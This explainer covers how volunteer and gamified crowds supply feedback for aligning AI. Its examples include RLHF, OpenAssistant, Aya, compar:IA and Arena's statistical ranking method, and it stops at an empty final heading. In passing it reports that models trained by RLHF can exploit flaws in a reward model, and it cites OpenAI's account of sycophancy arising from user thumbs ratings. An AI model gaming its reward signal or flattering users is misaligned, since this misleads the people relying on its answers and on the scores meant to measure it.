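# Volunteer and gamified crowds as sources of feedback for aligning AI

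## How human feedback shapes AI models, and where volunteers come in

Volunteer feedback is judgement about the behaviour of AI systems that people give without a wage, though they may get points, credits or free use of a model. Companies and researchers now rely on volunteers for much of the human opinion they use to rank, train and test chatbots. Volunteers give feedback in ways that range from clicking a thumbs-up button to playing online games about driverless cars. Most of this feedback is used for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and in line with their values.

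A language model needs human feedback because its first training teaches it to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

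A programmer cannot simply write rules for good answers, because "be helpful" has no definition that a computer could check. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to describe one in advance. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, give this as one reason developers collect feedback.

### From a judgement to a model's behaviour

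The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A question from a cat owner who has just got a dog and asks how to introduce the two can illustrate the steps. It comes from guidelines that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its paid annotators around the same time.

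The work starts with demonstrations, in which a person writes the answer a good assistant would give, such as advice to introduce the animals slowly, give each a safe place of its own, and see a vet if there is serious trouble. The developer then trains the model to imitate thousands of these examples. InstructGPT's set covered about 13,000 prompts.

The next kind of feedback, comparison, asks less of people. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one, a choice known as a pairwise vote. Suppose one answer recommends the slow introduction, and the other states that 70% of homes with several pets have this problem and that feeding the animals side by side at every meal always solves it. Anthropic's guidelines warn against the second answer because its advice is wrong and its statistic is invented. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time,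 which saves effort because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise results and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six.

The developer then trains a second AI model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Training raises the number for chosen answers and lowers it for rejected ones, until the gap between two answers' numbers predicts how likely people are to choose one over the other. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

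Reinforcement learning begins next. The language model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This loop can run without people. InstructGPT's loop used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. It also penalized the model for drifting too far from its starting point, because pushing the score too hard can exploit flaws in the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic study behind the cat-and-dog guidelines, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) repeated the cycle roughly every week, with new comparisons of answers from the newest models.

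A modest number of human choices can greatly improve a model trained this way. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Mistaken choices can have just as large an effect, because a reward model learns to predict what people pick and nothing in the process checks whether they picked well. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often chose answers containing web links that did not work. In one test, their reward model also scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections far above an answer that admitted ignorance. People had written both answers, however, so the pair was unlike the machine-written text in the training data.

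Human comparisons have a narrower role today than in 2022. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", which is all the training that follows next-word prediction. Another piece is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, while preference data mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. AI judges have also taken over part of the work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that such methods shift decisions from the people who contribute data to whoever sets up the judge. Human opinion is hardest to replace on questions without a checkable answer, which include most questions of value.

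### The small paid pools of the early studies

The early published work on RLHF for chatbots relied on very few people, all of them paid. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Anthropic's study had a core of around 30 "select" workers and a larger group who worked less regularly. Its demographic survey covered 28 of the select workers and 115 of the others. At one point in the project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

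These numbers were typical for the time. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 95 papers and found that most studies used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. Five people supplied half of the feedback for OpenAI's WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web. Of the 50 papers in the review that used human feedback to steer large language models, only nine documented their workforce properly.

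Ouyang and colleagues kept their pool of labellers small because they wanted close contact with them. They screened and trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They also tested whether their results depended on these particular people. A separate set of labellers, who had contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those inside it.

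That is fair evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but much weaker evidence about everybody else, because the new labellers came from the same two firms. People within each pool also often disagreed. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

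Researchers at both companies raised the question of legitimacy themselves. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their labellers, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, on prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source. The customers were unpaid, but they only supplied prompts and did not rate the answers. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organisation might build a shared set of preference data, with a wider range of people helping to decide how. Kirk and colleagues called for democratic and participatory ways of choosing whose feedback counts.

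One response is to pay more people. Meta recruited a paid panel of 15,000 participants in five countries through the polling firm YouGov for its Community Alignment Dataset. Another response is to let anyone take part, which costs far less per judgement but does not by itself make the pool representative. Ziems and colleagues warn that open schemes may favour researchers, AI enthusiasts and people in industrialised countries.

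### Five kinds of volunteer scheme

Volunteer schemes differ in what they ask people to do and how they use the answers. Some produce training data, while others rank finished models, test them, or inform the rules models should follow.

| Kind of scheme | What the participant does | What they get in return | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data projects, such as OpenAssistant | Writes questions and answers, and ranks other people's | Points, a place on a leaderboard, and a dataset that anyone can use | Trains models |
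| Arenas, such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) | Puts a question to two unnamed models and votes on the answers | Free use of the models, and their names after the vote | Ranks models; released votes can also train them |
| Rating buttons in products, such as ChatGPT's thumbs | Marks an answer as good or bad | Nothing directly, perhaps a better product later | Trains models and tests new versions |
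| Community Notes, on the social network X | Writes short notes that add context to posts, and rates other people's notes | A say in what other users see, and permission to write notes after rating well | Decides which notes appear; tests AI programs that write notes, and can train them |
| Moral games and citizen science, such as the Moral Machine | Chooses between outcomes in invented dilemmas, or does small research tasks | Entertainment, and often a comparison with other people's answers | Informs rules for machines, and supplies tests for models |

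Volunteers can provide feedback on a larger scale than early paid studies did. OpenAssistant, a project of the German non-profit LAION, had more than 13,000 contributors. Even a small language community can provide many preferences in a short time. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a two-week arena event for Basque speakers in which about 1,680 people gave 12,890 preferences.

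The volunteers gave fewer than eight preferences each on average. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts, or about 800 for each of its 40 contractors. A contractor who has completed hundreds of rankings has read the guidelines and seen difficult cases. A volunteer who casts eight votes relies mostly on their own taste, which makes it harder to apply a standard consistently but is useful for learning what many people like.

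The schemes also differ in how far people know that they are judging. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons on Arena: one answer is better, the other is better, they tie, or both are bad. The votes feed a public leaderboard, so their purpose is plain. Voting is optional, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that Arena's data therefore depend on people choosing first to use the site and then to vote.

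A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-down out of annoyance may influence a model without meaning to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for these ratings. The company used them as a reward signal when training one update to GPT-4o. It also uses them in A/B tests, in which it gives a candidate model to a small share of users and looks at how ratings and usage compare, to help decide whether to release the model.

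### Considered judgement as the yardstick

Collecting more votes does not establish how useful each one is. The cat owner, for example, may well choose the answer with the confident statistic and the simple trick, and mean it. A week later, having learned more from a bad scene at the food bowls and a talk with a vet, they would choose the other answer.

A person's considered judgement is what they endorse after receiving relevant information, taking time and hearing other views. The judgement is still their own. A vet can supply facts about animals, but the owner decides how much trouble to accept for a peaceful kitchen.

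Alignment researchers already recognise that people's choices can differ from their considered views. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes what people instruct, what they intend, what their choices reveal, what they would ideally prefer, and what is in their interest. Gabriel argues for principles of alignment that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. For simplicity, the OpenAI team trained InstructGPT on the intention that labellers inferred from each prompt, and left the larger problem unresolved.

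Researchers can't observe considered judgement directly, so they have to approximate it, for example by giving people evidence and time and then asking again. Even after reflection, two well-informed people can want different things from a chatbot, and no single model can satisfy both. Many votes don't need such a demanding standard. If two limericks differ only in how funny they are, people's first reaction is probably the best evidence available. Considered judgement matters most where an answer can please now and do harm later, as with medical advice, politics or a quarrel with a friend.

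Any volunteer scheme has to consider whether people vote sincerely and carefully, or click quickly for points or vote as a group to get a particular result. It also has to consider whose votes it collects, since participants choose themselves, and whether they would stand by their votes on reflection. A scheme can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The cat owner voted honestly, but honest votes from a million cat owners across every country could still have trained a model to recommend the food bowls.

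## Volunteer projects that write training data

OpenAssistant, the largest volunteer project of 2023, asked people to write answers as well as choose between them. It started that January, soon after the release of ChatGPT, as an attempt to build an open equivalent. Yannic Kilcher, one of its founders, said on the Super Data Science Podcast (*OpenAssistant*, 2023) that the team followed OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. The paper explained the method, but OpenAI had not released the human data behind it, so the team set out to collect its own.

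### How a conversation grew

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website that stored conversations as trees. An opening prompt forms the root, and every later message replies to the one above it, so any path down from the root reads as one conversation. For example, a question about introducing a dog to a cat might get two different answers, each with its own follow-up question.

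The site gave out one small task at a time, so volunteers didn't have to finish a tree and the project got useful work even from people who soon left. Volunteers could pick a type of task or take a random one, weighted towards what the project needed most.

Volunteers wanted to write far more opening prompts than the project could use, so a lottery decided which prompts to continue. Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues published, at most 100 trees could grow at once, and the site stopped asking for new prompts in a language once 1,000 were waiting. Three people also had to review each prompt, since dozens of later tasks might depend on it.

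Volunteers then replied as either the user or the assistant. Playing the assistant took the most work and often some research, yet many said they enjoyed it most. The guidelines for this role called for verified information and warnings about the risks of medical or legal advice, and prohibited pasting text from ChatGPT. Volunteers had more freedom when playing the user, and could ask for clarification, change their minds or take the conversation in a new direction.

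Other volunteers labelled each message for spam and rule-breaking, and could rate qualities such as humour and politeness on five-point scales. When a prompt had several answers, volunteers dragged them into order from best to worst. The guidelines required them to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length and their own beliefs. An answer that admitted ignorance belonged below a correct one but above a wrong one. Volunteers also had to look up facts and skip any message they could not judge. Rankings made this way are closer to considered judgement than quick votes are, but nothing stopped a hurried volunteer from ignoring the rules.

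The software tracked every tree through a series of states:

- **Initial prompt review:** volunteers check the opening prompt.
- **Growing:** volunteers add, label and rank replies.
- **End:** the tree has reached its target size, nine messages in the published settings.
- **Aborted low-grade:** reviewers have rejected the prompt as spam or unsuitable.
- **Halted by moderator:** a moderator has stopped the tree, or the software has done so because more than 25 people skipped the same reply task.

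A finished tree took a lot of labour. Writing nine messages and reviewing each one three times takes 36 tasks, not counting the ranking of answers.

### Merging rankings that disagree

Three volunteers ranked each set of answers, and they often disagreed. The project combined their rankings into one using a variant of Tideman's method, a 1987 voting rule also known as "ranked pairs".

Kilcher and colleagues give an example with three answers. Two people rank them A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. The method first breaks the rankings into pairs. All three people put A above C and B above C, but only two put A above B. It then accepts these results in order of strength, starting with the unanimous ones, which gives a merged ranking of A, B, C.

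The order of acceptance matters when majorities form a circle. Suppose seven people vote: three rank the answers A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three, so every answer loses to another. The method accepts the two stronger results and drops the third, which would close the circle. The merged ranking is again A, B, C. With only three voters and three answers, however, every result in a circle is two to one, so the ranking depends on how the software breaks the tie.

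The merged ranking also doesn't record how close the vote was. The reward model learned from every pair in the ranking by minimising the average of −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the higher-ranked and lower-ranked answers and σ converts their difference into a probability. The formula gave a two-to-one result the same weight as a unanimous one.

### Points, flags and the Trollboard

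OpenAssistant gave its volunteers points, with more for writing an assistant's reply than for writing an opening prompt. Volunteers rose through levels as their points added up, and the site had daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points came later and depended on how other users judged the work. Writers gained more points if others ranked their answers highly, and could lose points if others marked the answers as spam or voted them down. This made it harder to climb the leaderboards by submitting junk quickly.

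The software automatically removed messages that several people had flagged as spam. Moderators dealt with the harder cases, using a second leaderboard called the "Trollboard". It ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, so that a few moderators could check the most suspicious accounts first. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

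Text copied from ChatGPT was a particular threat because the project existed to collect human writing. The team banned people it caught copying and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some copied text probably remained.

They tested their moderation with Detoxify, which scores text for toxicity. Deleted messages had an average obscenity score of about 2.0%, and those that were kept averaged 0.6%. This suggests that moderation removed offensive messages, but it doesn't show whether polite, false answers got through. In a survey of 270 contributors, about 59% agreed that the messages they rated were of really high quality. More than 95% were glad to have taken part, though the team recruited respondents through its chat server, where the keenest people were easiest to reach.

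### What the volunteers produced

LAION's *open assistant released* (2023) announced the dataset on 15 April 2023, after only a few months of collection. More than 13,500 volunteers had contributed. The dataset held 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Machines wrote 8,576 of the messages. English and Spanish dominated, Spanish partly because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had promoted the project.

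Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees were complete, about one in six. Most of the others, 52,159, were single opening prompts still waiting in the lottery, because volunteers had supplied far more questions than they had time to answer, check and rank. The complete trees still contained 92,365 messages, more than half of the total.

Kilcher and colleagues used the data to train several open models of the time, first by having them imitate the volunteers' answers. This raised Falcon-40B's average score on a set of language-understanding tests from 72.3 to 74.0, while Pythia-12B's score was almost unchanged at 60.3. The paper calls the gains over untrained models consistent, which is slightly too generous given the Pythia result.

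The next step, RLHF, helped on some tests and hurt on others. These are the 2023 scores for a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters, with ChatGPT for comparison:

| Test | After imitation | After RLHF | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, average | 68.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Chat answers, rated by AI judges | 979 | 1068 | 1110 |
| OpenAI Evals, a mixed set of tasks | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
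| HumanEval, a programming test | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

AI judges rated the OpenAssistant model's answers higher after RLHF, but the model got worse at programming. OpenAI had reported more uniform gains for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that part of the difference came from the kind of answers people had ranked. OpenAI's labellers compared answers written by its own model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers compared answers written by other volunteers, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control. During RLHF, the reward model then had to score machine-written answers, with mistakes and habits that were rare in its training data.

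The explanation is plausible, and it fits Anthropic's trouble with the human-written answers about elections, where the mismatch was in the opposite direction. But it remained a hypothesis, which the team planned to test by having people rank the model's own answers.

### Aya and the problem of small languages

Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, ran a slower and more international project called Aya. It lasted a year and registered 2,997 people in 119 countries, according to *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), though the companion paper *Aya Model* (2024) gives 110 countries. The volunteers produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. They mainly wrote and improved examples for a model to imitate, whereas OpenAssistant also collected rankings for a reward model.

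About two-thirds of the pairs were new. The rest were edited versions of existing examples, some of which were machine translations. Contributors got two points for writing a new pair and up to three for reviewing an existing one: one for rating it, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the answer. They could filter the leaderboard by language to see, for example, how Tamil speakers compared with one another.

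At first the points measured only quantity. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic but misunderstood the format, using a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. Halfway through, the organisers added an "Aya Score", based on ratings from other people working in the same language. People then made more contributions, and longer ones. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the score, but they were also urging people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Length alone does not make an answer better, though longer examples did win somewhat more approval (the correlation was 0.27).

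Aya's contributors and their examples were spread unevenly across languages. Malagasy had 14,597 pairs and Kurdish had 79. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied every example, and in Zulu and Sindhi one person did. A model trained on such data may reproduce one volunteer's style and mistakes in Zulu. OpenAssistant also relied heavily on a few prolific users, but its largest languages did not depend on one person.

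Without volunteers, some of these languages might have had no such data. Aya's contributors cared about these languages for reasons that a paid labelling firm would struggle to reproduce. Telugu speakers added as many examples as they could find of *sathakam*, a traditional form of poetry that chatbots handled badly. Some contributors wrote with their grandparents. The project also lost a group of 35 Burmese volunteers, who had started strongly but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar.

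Even successful volunteer work was not always used to train a model. Wolof, a West African language, was not on the organisers' original list, but speakers contributed enough to get it into the dataset. *Aya Model* describes training on the volunteers' data without Wolof.

### Why OpenAssistant stopped

Kilcher announced the end of OpenAssistant in a video on 24 October 2023. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary, *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the dataset a success because others were already training on it, but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderation. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a GitHub discussion opened by JuliaBonita, a team member described a more basic problem, which was that the founders all had other jobs or projects and too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

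Kilcher said in the podcast that interest had also "waned", and a GitHub user wrote that many contributors had left after doing a great deal of work. JuliaBonita blamed poor communication by the leadership. Poor communication may have deepened the disappointment, but the lack of people to run the project would have been hard to overcome anyway. Aya's contributors were active for only five days on average, even with an organisation behind them. LAION published a second and final version of the OpenAssistant data and closed the project.

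A volunteer project that writes training data needs two kinds of contributors. Thousands of people will write a few prompts for fun, but a much smaller group has to moderate, repair the software and pay for computing, and keep going after the excitement fades.

### Open feedback projects since 2023

Later projects have mostly asked less of volunteers. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser extension that lets people donate their chats with AI models and rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Chats stay on the user's computer for 24 hours so that the user can delete private ones. The team acknowledged that the extension did not yet have many users. Two earlier projects, ShareGPT and Collective Cognition, were already inactive, although ShareGPT had published 90,000 conversations before it closed.

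FeeL, short for "Feedback Loop", tried to connect volunteers more directly to training. People could chat with a model in their own language and rate its answers or rewrite them to sound more natural. According to its description, *FeeL*, the project planned to use their responses for RLHF and improve the model in real time. It stayed small, with about 1,220 records listed on Hugging Face's *FeeL (Feedback Loop)* page, last updated in July 2025. By May 2026, the chat application displayed an error.

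Far larger collections now come from people using chatbots for their own purposes. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) lists WildChat-4.8M, whose public version has about 3.2 million conversations, and a set of preference votes from Arena. *MonitrLLM* (August 2026) objects that such collections treat conversations as generic data and that communities rarely get to decide what counts as success. Aya's contributors had more influence and, for example, argued with the organisers over whether a way of speaking was a language or a dialect.

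Paid projects can hire the people they need. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment Dataset, whose preference data came from 3,603 paid annotators, a smaller group than Meta's YouGov panel. The median annotator made 67 comparisons.

The largest recent volunteer effort outside English may be compar:IA, which the French government opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. It works much like Arena. Visitors need no account and receive no money, badges or rankings. The state pays for the computing, so the project avoids one of the costs that helped to end OpenAssistant.

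Many visitors probably take part spontaneously, as Termignon and colleagues infer from the lack of rewards. But schools and universities also use the site widely, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through Pix, a French platform for digital skills. Pupils who vote because a teacher has set the exercise are not exactly volunteers, even though they are unpaid.

compar:IA's votes compare machine-written answers, the kind of data that Kilcher and colleagues thought their reward model had lacked. Developers cannot use all of it, however. The French government publishes the data under an open licence, but answers from commercial models and some open ones are available only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. OpenAssistant's volunteers had to write their own answers, which was slow, but it meant that anyone could train on them.

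## How Arena turns blind votes into a ranking

Contributing to Arena takes much less effort than contributing to OpenAssistant did. Visitors don't have to write answers or read guidelines; they only need to ask one question and click once to vote. Arena reports more than 82 million votes so far.

Suppose the cat owner asks Arena how to introduce the new dog. The site sends the question to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The owner can ask both models a follow-up question before pressing one of the four voting buttons. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from the mode where visitors pick the two models themselves.

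Hiding the models' names stops people from voting for a favourite company. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the site's method, the software also discards conversations that mention a model or its maker, because an answer that includes "I am ChatGPT" is no longer anonymous.

Each remaining vote becomes one row in a table, which records the two models and the result. The basic ranking uses only these records and ignores the question.

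### The formula behind the scores

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns many pairwise results into one strength score per competitor. On Arena's scale, it gives the chance that model A beats model B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B on the right are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or ten wins for every loss.

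The leading models are much closer together than that. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 23 November with 1527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. The difference of −7 divided by 400 is −0.0175, and 10 to that power is about 0.96, so the leader should win 1/1.96, or 51%, of contests between the two. It should win about 53% against Claude Fable 5.2, which was seventh with 1503. Even the 30th-placed model, with 1482 points, should beat the leader 44% of the time.

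Arena's software chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, the best fit puts A 70 points ahead. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against a third model, C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, before anyone has compared them. If real votes between A and C don't match this prediction, the software chooses the scores that best fit all three results.

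The formula has no place for ties. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain that Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win for each side. They also point out that only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so Arena fixed the scale by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, 1,114 points.

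Reward model training uses the same Bradley–Terry formula. OpenAssistant's reward model used it to convert the gap between two answers' scores into a probability, with one unit of score equal to about 174 Arena points. Arena scores whole models and a reward model scores single answers, but both rely on the assumption that one number can describe how good something is for everybody who might judge it.

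### Margins of error and the choice of pairs

Arena gives each score a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527, plus or minus 10 points, from 4,262 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model with 84,188 votes, had a margin of 3 points. Halving a margin takes roughly four times as many votes. Arena would need around 10,000 direct votes between two models to tell a true 51% win rate from an even split.

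Chiang and colleagues use the intervals to produce a more cautious ranking. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. By this rule, the top four models in the rounded November figures share first place, and the next six share third because only two models are clearly ahead of them. Sorting the same ten models by score would put each in a separate place.

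The intervals account only for random sampling error. They would be just as narrow if every voter made the same mistake, or if the voters were very different from the wider public.

Arena also chooses which models to compare. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues published, it favours pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so early votes reduce it far more than later ones. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 100 votes is about 1,000 times as likely to be chosen next as one with 10,000.

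In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the overall scores, which took 16,400 votes with this method and 17,200 with random pairing.

Uneven pairing could distort the scores, so the software gives more weight to votes on pairs of models it rarely shows. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement that it had released its ranking code, mentions a similar correction for models with few battles. Anyone can use the code to recalculate a ranking from the votes Arena publishes.

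### Separating style from substance

In 2024, several small models ranked surprisingly high. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, suggested that voters were partly rewarding long answers and attractive formatting. The group responded with style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates and removes the effect of length and formatting on votes.

Style control adds extra terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

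P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γz)

Here a and b are the two models' strengths, σ converts the total into a probability, and z measures how much longer A's answer is. The software estimates γ, which measures how much length sways voters, from the same votes it uses to estimate the strengths. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, γ rises and models lose the credit they had gained from writing longer answers.

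LMSYS defined z as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then normalised the result. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold type had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. Between two equally strong models, one unit of extra length on this scale would give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. When LMSYS ignored length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of their appeal came from appearing in longer answers.

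Some models moved a long way, as these ranks from August 2024 show:

| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The adjustment can also remove too much. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning or covers a danger that the shorter one missed. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and could not separate useful length from padding. It said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two, for example by showing some voters a padded version of the same answer.

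Arena has since extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added terms for emoji and emotional tone. Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models, and in May it began counting the votes from these battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias.

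These two corrections are easy to defend, since appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better. Correcting for length and warmth is harder to justify because some people do want a long or friendly answer. According to its data guide, Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can choose.

### Do voters agree with careful checkers?

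Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having other people judge the same answers more carefully. They gave graduate students at Berkeley, whom they call experts, 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

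| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, the two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The win rates fit that explanation, since both experts favoured the stronger model more often than the voters did. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on questions without a right answer.

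Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because the contests were so one-sided. Two people who both usually pick GPT-4 Turbo will often agree even if neither reads the answers. Leaving ties aside, voters and experts choosing independently at these win rates would agree 67% to 75% of the time. Their actual agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points higher in three of the four comparisons and slightly lower in the other. The experts' agreement with each other was only 4 to 11 points above chance.

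The test shows that voters and careful checkers pick the same winner when one model is clearly better. It gives little evidence about whether voters can separate today's top-ranked models, which are closer in quality and probably make mistakes that are harder to spot.

The ranking also depends on which questions people ask. In a small test with an AI judge, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of prompts about film recommendations. Arena counts a vote on a film recommendation as much as one on code, although it may give almost no information about which model is more capable.

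### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the model in first place. Because checking every possible set of deletions would take far too long, their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking exactly. It can miss a fragile ranking, but the recalculation confirms any change it reports.

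Deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap the two versions of GPT-4 at the top of the ranking. In both votes, one of the leading versions had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry fit adjusts scores according to the difference between the actual and predicted results. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its score in proportion to 0.05, while a loss lowers it in proportion to 0.95. When Huang and colleagues showed the two votes to an AI judge, it rated both choices as atypical. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that the voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

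A small share of votes could also change the leader in other rankings. It took 28 of 29,845 votes in Arena's ranking for questions about images, and 61 of 24,469 in its ranking for web search. In a ranking of NBA teams, 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team. MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was less sensitive. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

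The method that found those two votes searches for the most damaging deletions, and almost any near-tie would fail that test. Random deletions do much less harm. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the Arena votes at random, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other ranking they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100.

More worryingly, deleting 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed which models shared first place even in the cautious ranks based on confidence intervals, which should already allow for near-ties. The study is good reason to ignore the order of the top few models, but much less reason to doubt that they belong near the top.

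Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative questions and having someone review the votes. Arena has made several changes that relate to the same weaknesses, though its changelog does not present them as responses to this study. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. It also began marking scores as "preliminary" for models that it had tested anonymously before release and that did not yet have enough fresh votes. In November 2025 it added a ranking based only on expert-level questions, about 5.5% of the total, and reported that these questions separate models more sharply. Arena also expects the votes from converted chats to narrow the intervals and settle ranks faster.

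More votes will mostly help with older models. New models often enter near the top with only a few thousand votes, as three of the top seven had in November 2026, so the ranks that get the most attention are often based on the fewest votes. Extra votes also don't address vote rigging, or companies that privately test many versions of a model and publish the best.

### What a single score hides

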